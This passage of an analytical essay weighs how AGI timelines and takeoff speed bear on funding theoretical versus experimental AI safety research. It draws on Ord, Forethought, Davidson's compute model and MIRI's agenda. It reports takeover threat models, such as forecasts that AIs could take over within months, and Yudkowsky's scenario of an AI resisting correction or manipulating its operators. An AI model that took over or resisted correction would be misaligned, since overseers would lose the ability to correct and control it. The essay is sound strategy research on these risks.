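If AGI comes sooner, what researchers learn from experiments on today's models is also more likely to apply to it, because new methods have less time to replace current ones. Ord points out that nine years before he was writing, there were no large language models, and nobody had invented the transformer, the type of neural network they use. He thinks AI's core technology could change as much again by 2035.

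If a new approach had a 10 percent chance each year of displacing the present one, then starting from 2026, AGI arriving in 2028 would have an 81 percent chance (0.9^2) of still using the present approach. That chance falls to 39 percent for 2035 and 14 percent for 2045. The 10 percent is only an illustration, but any constant yearly chance would make present experiments less informative about a more distant AGI. Researchers could run new experiments on whatever replaced today's models, so a late date is a reason to postpone some experiments rather than abandon them.

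But the arrival date is only partial evidence of how AGI will work. In Forethought's scenario for 2035, AI may have hit the limits of current methods and slumped until something new revived it, or current methods may have improved more slowly than people hoped. Experiments on language models would be much more useful in the second case. And if Steven Byrnes is right that the first superintelligence will use a brain-like learning algorithm, those experiments would be a poor guide to it even if it arrived next year.

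In 2016, MIRI separated the question of when AI would match people from the question of whether it would resemble existing machine learning. It took no position on either in its general research agenda. About half of its research team then moved to the machine-learning agenda, which covered what to do if such techniques did lead to AGI. Jessica Taylor, who led that work, listed two separate assumptions behind it, though she was not confident in either: that AGI would probably look like a more powerful version of current systems, and that it would probably arrive within a couple of decades.

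Taylor also explained how someone who rejected both assumptions could still support the agenda. They might think that the parts of AGI that resemble machine learning are the easiest to study now, and that later discoveries are unlikely to make them irrelevant. Or they might expect AGI to be far off but prioritize the possibility that it arrives early, because that would be more urgent.

Beliefs about which methods will work also affect when people expect AGI. Many people expect it soon because they think existing methods are nearly good enough. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, July 2026), Ord says that AGI may need new ideas if more computing power has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s. If a donor expects AGI soon because they are confident in language models, that confidence could also explain why they prefer to fund experiments.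 Their grants would then closely match their timelines even if the expected date had not affected their choice.

Theory can still be useful if AGI closely resembles existing models. Taylor wrote that agent foundations problems apply to machine-learning systems as well as to other kinds of AI. But theory loses an advantage over experiments in that case, because its main attraction is that it might still apply if AGI turns out to be unlike anything researchers can test.

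### Time for people and ideas to accumulate

Critch estimated that the world spent about $8.9 million on AI alignment in 2016, including $5.25 million on technical research. That research was spread across 24 projects with a median budget of $100,000 a year. A field that small could become many times larger in 20 years but not in two, so whether people should do research or help the field grow depended on how soon they expected AGI.

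In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that most direct research should wait because it was hard to know so far ahead which problems would matter. The surveys he cited had median dates of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI, which left 25 to 35 years. He thought it plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later. He thought recruiting people, or finding out which problems mattered most, could be ten times more valuable if done early.

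This makes the usual pairing of long timelines with theory seem less convincing. A long wait gives theorists time to finish, but also gives donors time to build the field and choose their problems with more information. If Ord was right, a donor in 2014 who expected AGI in 2045 should have paid mainly for recruitment and strategy and left most theory and experiments for later.

Ord argued for starting some research early mainly because extra staff cannot always speed up work in which each stage depends on the one before, a property he called "serial depth". Logical induction is an example from theory. In late 2015, MIRI researchers divided the problem of reasoning about unproved mathematical statements into two parts. In 2016 they found a single method that solved both, and only then could they apply it to decision theory and to the problem of AI systems trusting themselves, so extra staff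 could not have started on those applications in 2015.

Ord was least sure of this argument because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He also allowed for some early research to check whether a risk was real or to make the subject respectable among academics.

Short timelines remove most of these options. *Broad Timelines* lists foundational research among projects that take years to produce benefits, along with doctorates, student training programmes and the founding of new research fields. Forethought judges that outreach to students is worth much less if AI automates AI research by 2027 than if it does so by 2035. With the earlier date, people who already have the skills would have to do most of the work.

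A later arrival date also allows more time for resources to grow. Forethought reports that effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, its resources would be 2 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and 6 to 56 times as large by 2045.

If the benefit of research is again *k* ln *R*, a donor's influence depends on their share of the work. A donor who pays for 1 percent adds about 0.01*k*, however large the total is. Waiting longer makes no difference to a donor's influence if their money grows as fast as the field. It increases their influence if their money grows faster, and decreases it if governments and companies enter and reduce their share.

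### Leverage under different timelines

In January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill of Forethought tried to work out which of these effects is strongest. They compared scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, they asked how much good a person or donor could do if it came true, which they call leverage, regardless of how likely it was. They concluded that work to prevent an AI takeover probably has the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years, with research and other direct work doing best towards the short end of that range and money towards the long end.

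People often argue that short timelines offer more leverage because an AI takeover is more likely and fewer people are working to prevent one. Taylor and MacAskill accept both points. By 2035, governments and other donors will have had longer to notice the danger and will do more of the work themselves. But Taylor and MacAskill also think it is difficult to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, because new organisations would have no time to grow and new researchers no time to train, so skilled people would be scarcer than money. With more time, donors could fund larger projects and perhaps pay for research by human-level AIs, which they could scale up much faster than a human staff.

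Their other main argument concerns the value of a future without a takeover. Preventing a takeover achieves more if that future is likely to go well, so they multiplied the possible reduction in risk by the future's expected value. Each of them estimated that value by multiplying four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people seizes nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe occurs, that enough of the people with power have good values, and that these people avoid serious mistakes in developing their values and reconciling them with other people's.

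Taylor's result was 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill's was 0.044 and 0.068. The future was therefore worth about 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 scenario. A researcher would have to reduce the risk of takeover by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as a one-point reduction in the 2035 scenario. Taylor and MacAskill thought it plausible that experienced people who could start immediately would achieve the larger reduction, but they were less convinced about donors.

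Both gave 2045 a lower value than 2035, mainly because they thought authoritarian countries, particularly China, would have more influence by then. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, but the published figure is 0.14, which seems to be a small error. Correcting it reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93 percent to about 75 percent but doesn't change the order.

Taylor and MacAskill wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They published the analysis as a rough note and described many of the probabilities as "illegible guesses". Their overall values differ by a factor of three to five. Their conclusion applies only to preventing a takeover. For work that would improve the future in other ways, they thought timelines of more than ten years had the most leverage.

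They also expected takeoff to be slower if AGI came later, and some of the advantages they gave to 2035, such as more warning and a longer period to hire AI researchers, come from that slower takeoff. If takeoff were the same in every scenario, a later date would still give donors more time to build organisations and learn which projects work. That still favours somewhat later dates for money, but less strongly.

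A range of two to ten years would leave time for Critch's 5-year agenda and perhaps the 10-year one. A new 15-year programme would finish too late, unless its early results were useful or something sped it up. But by 2026, agent foundations was already ten years into the 15 that Critch had allowed for it, so a donor considering it then should have asked how much work remained rather than how long the whole programme would take.

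### Planning without a known date

In 2026, Ord advised planning for the whole range of plausible dates. He compared the situation to that of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan because a year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava. But if it does nothing else and the eruption takes ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

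The same reasoning supports funding both safeguards that are ready now and theory that needs a decade. In the July 2026 interview, Ord recommended that researchers specialise rather than each do some of both, as long as somebody is preparing for each plausible period. He said the risk of finishing late might reduce a five-year project's value by 20 or even 50 percent, but that this would hardly matter if the project could do ten times as much good as the alternative. He suspects people reject such projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived first.

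*Broad Timelines* also argues that work that helps immediately is worth more because AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of missing the deadline. He still believes people working on AI safety undervalue projects lasting five years or more, though he admits that nobody knows exactly how the field divides its effort.

*Enough about AI timelines* is more sceptical about using forecasts at all. It argues that if someone changes plans whenever a new model shifts their timelines, the plans were probably not robust enough. This is good advice for anyone who switches projects based on a median date. It applies less to a donor who compares a project's length with the full range of forecast dates, because a small shift in the forecast usually changes the project's value only slightly. In Ord's example, if the chance of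 transformative AI within five years rose from 20 to 30 percent, a five-year project would lose one eighth of its expected value.

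## How the two beliefs depend on each other, with a worked comparison

Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, but forecasters who change their estimate of one usually change the other too, because both depend on how hard AI research is and how much computing power developers have. A donor who ignores this link may misjudge the chance that AGI comes soon and takeoff is fast, which is the worst combination for safety research.

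Altman has argued that an early AGI makes a gradual takeoff more likely, while most recent forecasts associate early AGI with a faster takeoff. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, even the early dates in the AI 2027 scenario may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, because reaching AGI soon does not mean a sudden jump has to follow. Even without a sudden jump, progress could still be fast.

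### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is existing computing power that developers could use at once. If scientists discover how to build AGI when suitable chips are scarce, they can run only a few copies, and they have to wait for factories to make more chips before they can run many copies or train a much larger successor. If they make the same discovery ten years later, when chips are cheap and plentiful, they can immediately run millions of copies and set them to work on AI research, which would make takeoff much faster.

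In his 2023 statement of OpenAI's plans, Altman wrote that this effect made shorter timelines more likely to lead to a slower takeoff. He also thought shorter timelines would make coordination easier. The two outsiders who reconstructed OpenAI's reasoning explained that only a handful of companies were then at the frontier, all Western and most supportive of safety work. Such companies might agree to slow down mid-takeoff, which would be harder for a larger and more varied group.

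The outsiders also described how an overhang could build up, for example through a new kind of chip, a rush of investment or a ban on large training runs. Factories could keep making chips during a ban. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that the world's AI compute doubles every six months. At that rate, developers would end a two-year ban with 16 times the compute they started with.

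An early AGI leaves less time to prepare, so Altman's argument also works only if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Christiano has pointed out that losing a year now to gain half a year later is an even trade if later years are twice as useful. He thought most safety work at the time was at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe, which would make the trade very good. Even so, he judged that faster AI progress had probably done more harm than good since about GPT-3.

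The overhang claim puzzled one reader of Altman's statement, because if AGI arrives very soon, companies will still be spending far less on compute than they could, and so could add much more of it soon afterwards. The reader suggested that Altman might be using "overhang" to mean the gap between the compute that the first, clumsy AGI needs and the smaller amount that better designs would need. The reader agreed that an early AGI means a smaller overhang in that sense.

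Both points can be right, because an early AGI starts with fewer chips at a time when the number of chips is growing quickly. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, which is long enough for compute to grow eightfold. In the model, research speed grows only with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so eight times the compute makes research about 2.8 times as fast, before counting any improvement in the AI itself. Developers with an eightfold overhang would get that speed-up on the first day instead of over 18 months. Altman's argument seems stronger against a takeoff of days or weeks than against one of a year or two.

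Companies also have limited control over the speed of takeoff, which depends mostly on the technology. One commenter on the outsiders' post guessed that if the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, accelerating AI would cut humanity's odds of survival from 1 percent to zero. If overhangs matter a lot and alignment is only "tricky", the commenter guessed, it might raise them from 5 percent to 50. A company that follows Altman's reasoning is betting that the second case is true.

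### Davidson's compute model

Tom Davidson built the best-known model of takeoff while working for Open Philanthropy. It uses "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Halving the calculations an algorithm needs for the same result counts as much as doubling the number of chips. Davidson measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

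His takeoff begins when AI could do 20 percent of the tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic importance in 2022, and ends when it could do all of them. The extra effective compute needed to get from the first point to the second is the "difficulty gap". The length of takeoff is then

takeoff time = difficulty gap ÷ speed of crossing it.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give three cases.

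| Case | Difficulty gap (orders of magnitude) | Speed (orders of magnitude a year) | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | About 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

He based the speed on the previous decade, when the effective compute in the largest training runs grew by about one order of magnitude a year. Higher spending contributed 0.5 of that, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper chips 0.1. During takeoff he expected spending to add only 0.3, because budgets and chip supply are limited. But AI would be helping with the research by then, so he doubled the contributions from algorithms and cheaper chips, to 0.8 and 0.2.

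The size of the gap is much harder to estimate. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and making an AI model three times larger takes about ten times as much training compute. If chimpanzees could not do even 20 percent of human tasks, the gap might be only one order of magnitude. Automating a fifth of a job is also difficult when all the parts depend on each other, so AI might not do much useful work until it can do nearly everything.

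On the other hand, AI is far better suited to some tasks than others. Davidson observed that people may already have automated more than 80 percent of the mental work done in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise take over a fifth of today's tasks long before it could do them all. He settled on three to four orders of magnitude.

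Davidson acknowledged that the 20 percent starting point is arbitrary, so he also reported doubling times for the years before full automation. In the median case, world output doubles every 21 years when full automation is a decade away, every 8.4 years when it is five years away, and every 0.7 years in the final year. Over the same decade, the doubling time for algorithm quality falls from 2.9 years to 0.2.

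The model contains no sudden jumps, but it can produce a takeoff of six months. It leaves out possible shortages of training data and assumes that people put new AI to work without delay. Davidson gave a 25 percent chance to a takeoff of less than a year, 50 percent to less than three years and 80 percent to less than ten.

Davidson's definition of takeoff ends at AGI, where Bostrom's begins. Davidson thought superintelligence would more likely than not arrive within a year of AGI. His three-year median is therefore mostly a forecast of how long researchers will have with AI that is powerful but still below human level at some tasks. That period is useful for experiments on systems resembling the dangerous ones, even if superintelligence arrives soon afterward.

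### Which way the correlation runs

Davidson lists being close to training AGI as a reason to expect a small compute gap between AI that can do 20 percent of the economy's tasks and AGI, and being far from it as a reason to expect a big one. If AGI is only three orders of magnitude away and present AI cannot yet do 20 percent of those tasks, the gap must be smaller than three orders of magnitude. When he reduced the compute needed for AGI by a factor of 100,000, the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year rose from 25 to 40 percent. In this respect, a fast takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early.

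But Davidson also found the opposite effect. If the difficulty of AGI stays the same and the gap is larger, AI becomes useful and speeds up research earlier, so AGI arrives sooner, after a longer takeoff. In his full model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed AGI by three years.

A simplified version shows how both results can be true. Let AGI be *D* orders of magnitude away and the difficulty gap be *G*. If progress runs at speed *u* before the gap and *v* across it, then

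years to AGI = (*D* − *G*)/*u* + *G*/*v*, and takeoff time = *G*/*v*.

The table uses *D* = 8, with *u* = 1 and *v* = 1.3 except in the last row. The value of *D* is only an illustration.

| Assumption | Years to AGI | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 3.5 | 7.2 | 2.7 years |
| Gap of 1 | 7.8 | 0.8 years |
| Gap of 6 | 6.6 | 4.6 years |
| Gap of 3.5, with both speeds halved | 14.4 | 5.4 years |

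In the first three rows, where only the gap changes, an earlier AGI comes with a longer takeoff, as Altman expects. Between the first and last rows, a later AGI comes with a longer takeoff, because slower research both delays AGI and lengthens takeoff. Whether a forecaster should associate earlier AGI with a longer or shorter takeoff depends on whether they are more unsure about the gap or the speed of research.

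Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if AI research becomes fully automated late, partly because progress takes longer when each improvement is harder, as in the last row. Forethought also argues that AI could speed up its own development by writing better software, designing better chips or helping to build more of them. Improving software is the quickest of the three because it needs no new factories, and AI will probably automate it first. An early takeoff could therefore run mainly on software, whereas a late one is more likely to depend on chip production.

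The AI Futures Project found a similar pattern in its December 2025 model. In 17 percent of all simulations, there was a strong feedback loop, in which each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took less than 70 percent as long as the one before. The share was 35 percent among simulations in which AI surpassed the best human programmers in 2027. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the modellers built in some of the correlation by assuming that an AI that improves quickly at coding will also tend to improve quickly at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.

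Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, was not sure the correlation had the right sign. Part of him thought takeoff should be extremely fast on longer timelines, because so much compute would have accumulated and the first methods to work would probably use it inefficiently. This is close to Altman's argument, although Kokotajlo is far more worried about short timelines than Altman.

Most donors are probably most uncertain about how difficult AI research will be, which favours Forethought's view. Altman's view would be more convincing if a single missing idea delayed AGI while companies kept buying chips, or if governments banned large training runs but not chip production.

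### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

Davidson's original settings put AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. GATE, a related model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034. In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a simpler model with 8 adjustable quantities, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. METR's model predicts that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research by late 2032 (*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, 2026).

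Newer work on takeoff, such as Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), mainly examines whether better software could drive takeoff without more chips. The answer depends on a quantity called *r*, which compares the growth in AI's research labour with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI has automated the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1.

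Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues report that the limited data available would rule out a takeoff driven by software alone if experiments need more compute as the largest models grow, but nobody knows whether they do. They also list the supply of data, the tasks hardest for AI and the length of training runs as possible limits. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* adds that millions of automated researchers might struggle to divide up their work and combine the results.

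In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave forecasters some direct evidence. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

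Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply for research labour. Growth in compute supplies part of the progress and has not sped up, so algorithms would have to be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

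The report surprised the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. All of them now think AI will probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows it down.

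In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson treated the findings as strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after AI automates the research. Anthropic's doubling counts against the most extreme form of the compute objection, that extra research labour barely helps, but compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He was less confident of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project seemed to be, and wrote that it "could still go either way".

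Christiano, who popularised the idea of a slow takeoff, has also changed his forecast. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. So the same findings have led forecasters to expect both an earlier AGI and a faster takeoff, which is the correlation Forethought describes. These findings come mostly from a single company, though, and do not show what would happen if AGI arrived in 2045 with 20 more years of chips available.

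### A worked comparison

The numbers in this comparison are illustrative. Suppose theory takes 15 years, the figure Critch gave for agent foundations, and one cycle of experiment takes six months. Suppose also that AGI arrives in either 8 or 25 years. The "feedback window" is the time between the first systems similar enough to dangerous ones to learn from and the last moment when people can still correct their mistakes. In this comparison, it lasts either three months or four years.

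For simplicity, we assume the window opens when AGI arrives. Theory is useful if researchers finish it before the window closes, and experiments are useful if researchers can complete at least one experimental cycle within the window.

| AGI arrives in | Feedback window | Window closes in year | 15-year theory | Cycles of experiment | Research that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 4 years | 12 | 3 years late | 8 | Experiments |
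| 8 years | 3 months | 8.25 | Almost 7 years late | 0 | Neither |
| 25 years | 4 years | 29 | 14 years early | 8 | Both |
| 25 years | 3 months | 25.25 | About 10 years early | 0 | Theory |

With these numbers, theoretical research is useful only if AGI arrives late enough for theorists to finish, whereas the value of experiments depends on the length of the window. A fast takeoff makes theory more important by ruling out experiments, but it doesn't help theorists finish on time.

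If theory took only 3 years, it would help in all four cases. Shortening it from 15 years to 10 would make a difference only when AGI comes in 8 years and the window is long, and experiments already help in that case. For theory to help when AGI is close and takeoff is fast, theorists would have to finish in about 8 years.

Suppose a donor gives a 60 percent chance to AGI in 8 years and a 70 percent chance to a gradual takeoff, with a four-year window. If the two are independent, the chance that neither kind of research helps is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent. If Altman is right about the correlation, gradual takeoff might be 90 percent likely given short timelines, and the chance that neither helps falls to 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percent. If Forethought is right, that 90 percent might be only 60 percent, and the chance rises to 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percent.

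The next table gives the chance of each result. The overall probability of a gradual takeoff is 70 percent in every row, so a higher probability under short timelines means a lower one under long timelines.

| Chance of gradual takeoff if AGI comes in 8 years | Only experiments pay | Only theory pays | Both pay | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (independent) | 42% | 12% | 28% | 18% |
| 90% | 54% | 24% | 16% | 6% |
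| 60% | 36% | 6% | 34% | 24% |

In every row, theory works 40 percent of the time and experiments 70 percent. A donor who can fund only one, and who thinks they are equally valuable when they work, should choose experiments whatever the correlation.

The correlation matters more to a donor who already funds experiments and is thinking of adding theory. The chance that theory is the only useful research is 24 percent on Altman's view, but only 6 percent on Forethought's. This is a little surprising, since people usually cite Altman's argument in favour of experiments. But if early AGI tends to bring a gradual takeoff, most fast takeoffs happen late, when theorists have had time to finish their work.

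If theory research takes 3 years, the correlation no longer matters to this donor. Theory is then the only useful research in every fast takeoff, which has a 30 percent chance in all three rows, and at least one of the two kinds of research is now useful in every case.

The comparison undervalues experiments because it excludes anything researchers learn from them before AGI. In 8 years they could complete 16 cycles on earlier models. If the lessons had a 50 percent chance of applying to AGI, the chance that neither kind of research helps would fall from 18 to 9 percent in the independent case. Partial results from theory could lower that chance further.

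But eight years no longer counts as a short timeline. If AGI arrives in one year and the window lasts three months, even a theory that takes three years to develop would come almost two years too late. With a four-year window, theorists would finish it with two years to spare.

AI might also make the experiments faster. At the tenfold speed Cotra estimates for Anthropic's researchers, six months of thinking would take less than three weeks, so several rounds would fit into a three-month window. Retraining is harder to speed up. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more, so the window might end before developers had retrained their model once.

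## MIRI and the donors who paid for theory in advance

MIRI is where fear of a fast takeoff is most likely to have led people to fund theory, because it combined Yudkowsky's belief in a fast takeoff with a largely mathematical programme. MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". But an organisation that believes in a fast takeoff can choose theory for other reasons, so the arguments MIRI and its donors made are better evidence of a link than the combination alone.

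### Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Yudkowsky developed his own version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. He wrote that people can learn and practise but cannot redesign their brains, which have hardly changed in ten thousand years, whereas an AI could rewrite its whole program, including the part that does the rewriting.

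Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked when AI self-improvement would keep going and when it would run out. He borrowed the quantity *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. For AI, it is roughly how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

| Value of *k* | Yudkowsky's name for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
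| Below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Each gain leads to a smaller one, and progress soon levels off |
| Slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | Many AIs gradually speed up the world economy, and people have some chance to react |
| Far above 1 | Intelligence explosion | One AI improves its own software or acquires more computing power, and quickly outgrows everyone else |

In one kind of fizzle, an AI's gain is only the logarithm of the work it puts in. If it starts with 1,000 units of work, the gain is ln 1,000, or about 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the gain to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

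The time between rounds matters as much as *k*. In the first nuclear pile, *k* was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled after about 1,156 rounds. This took two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that atoms release late. If the immediately released neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, each doubling would have taken a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself in short rounds, using better software and rented computers, instead of waiting for new chip factories.

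His main evidence that *k* is large comes from human evolution. The fossil record shows no sign that each improvement in the brain took ten times as long as the one before, even though natural selection is slow and wasteful. If steady pressure from outside could improve brains this much, he argued, minds that improve themselves should accelerate. As he acknowledged, this evidence comes almost entirely from one line of apes, and engineers may find different steps difficult. Forecasters now try to answer much the same question by estimating *r* with data from AI research.

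Yudkowsky was less sure about the exact speed of takeoff than his reputation suggests. He wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence "might be months or years", or days or seconds. A period of years would count as gradual.

He was even less sure about dates. His median for the arrival of such an AI was 45 years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, and he summed up his position as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". He thought a good forecast of the date would be extremely useful but saw no way to get one. He had more hope of learning how fast AI would improve near human level, which would determine whether the world had time to react. His beliefs about takeoff affected what he thought people should do, at least in 2013, when he wrote that being simply wrong about the explosion would mean "a drastic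 policy shift".

The 2008 chapter connects an intelligence explosion to the need for early theory. Yudkowsky wrote that firm foundations take years to build and that people need them before AGI exists, because an AI smarter than its programmers might resist correction. He imagined developers who train an AI to value smiling human faces. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing what its makers want, so its behaviour would not reveal the flaw in what it learned. Once it is powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, which fit what it learned equally well.

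He assumed large jumps in intelligence partly because he thought them likely and partly because he considered it the cautious assumption. He also wanted any plan to work if no jump came, and argued that the technical work would leave people better off either way. This makes his case for theory less dependent on his forecast. But doing better than no preparation is a low standard. A donor who expects a gradual takeoff also has to ask whether the same money would do more good if spent on experiments.

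### The 2014 agenda

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) turned MIRI's concerns into a list of mathematical problems. One of them involves the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose an AI plays against an exact copy of itself. An AI that uses the usual causal reasoning will treat the copy's choice as fixed and defect. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same choice, so the AI would do better to cooperate.

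Nobody had a general theory that gave sensible answers in such cases. A general theory would also have to cover a copy written in a different programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98 percent of the time. Soares and Fallenstein thought real AIs would need such a theory, because they would deal with others who could partly predict their actions.

Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting with theory mainly because of the limits of testing. In a 2002 experiment, researchers used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting circuit used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the parts of the board that seemed relevant would not have produced this solution. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a superintelligence would find even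 stranger solutions, so even extensive tests would not justify confidence in it. Its designers would also need to know precisely what problem it should solve and why it would solve that problem. They could not know why until the system existed, but they could already work on specifying the problem.

Soares and Fallenstein used chess as their model for this kind of progress. In 1836 the writer Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how a machine could do it in principle, by examining every possible continuation and working backwards from the results. No computer can do this for a whole game, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their shortcuts are supposed to approximate. MIRI hoped to find something similar for intelligence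 in general. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them, but thought it "crucial that the theory come first" where mistakes could kill people.

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, but intelligence may have no such simple ideal. Soares and Fallenstein did correctly foresee that developers might build very capable systems from methods they barely understood. Today's language models can do much of the work of programmers and mathematicians, and nobody needed MIRI's theory to build them. People still dispute whether the theory is necessary to make such systems safe.

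Very little of this depends on takeoff speed. In a section called "Why Start Now?", Soares and Fallenstein asked readers to imagine how foolish people would feel if they urgently needed a mature theory in a few decades and the field had not advanced. They suspected that fear of wasted effort biased those who preferred to wait. They also wrote that the work would help whether smarter-than-human AI came in ten years or a hundred. But by Critch's later estimate of 15 years, agent foundations would be too late if AI came in ten, and if it came in a hundred, there would be plenty of time to build up the field before choosing problems.

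Soares and Fallenstein brought up the intelligence explosion mainly when discussing how much theory people could leave to AI. They wrote that early smarter-than-human systems might do much of the work of designing later ones, so researchers should concentrate on problems they could not safely hand over. One example was "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it, because an AI with a motive to manipulate its operators would be a poor choice for that research. They also thought people needed to understand a task before delegating it. For instance, nobody could usefully have asked an AI to find good ways of updating probabilities before understanding the basic rules of probability.

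They also warned that developers might learn enough to start an intelligence explosion before anyone knew how to make the result safe, and that the leading team would then be tempted to cut corners.

If takeoff were gradual, the points about high stakes, testing and delegation would mostly still hold. The case for starting immediately would be weaker, because researchers could do some of the theory later, when they would have advanced systems to study and AI to help them. So fear of a fast takeoff added urgency to an argument that relied mainly on other reasons. MIRI also chose problems that others neglected. Soares and Fallenstein called methods for proving programs correct "absolutely crucial" but left them out because many computer scientists already studied them.

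### The objection that theory needs a prototype

When MIRI published the agenda, one reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of AI safety before advanced AI existed. The reader thought that safety and capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype helps a great deal in thinking about safety. Another comment was about bridges and aircraft, whose engineers knew the relevant laws of physics but still needed experiments to find out how materials and air flow would behave.

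Soares agreed that a prototype of a generally intelligent system would be immensely valuable, and that practical work was necessary before and after theory. But no such prototype existed, and he thought it unwise to neglect safety until one did. Readers suggested several AI projects that MIRI could study in the meantime, such as CogPrime, which combined many methods of learning and reasoning. Soares considered these projects useful tools that were unlikely to become AGI, so he did not expect safety experiments on them to remain relevant.

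A critic replied that the human brain is a collection of rules of thumb with no rigorous method for the problems on MIRI's list, so there might be no ideal form of intelligence for the theory to describe. Soares accepted that developers could perhaps reach AGI by adding rules of thumb until something worked, but he thought the resulting AGI would be much more likely to be dangerous.

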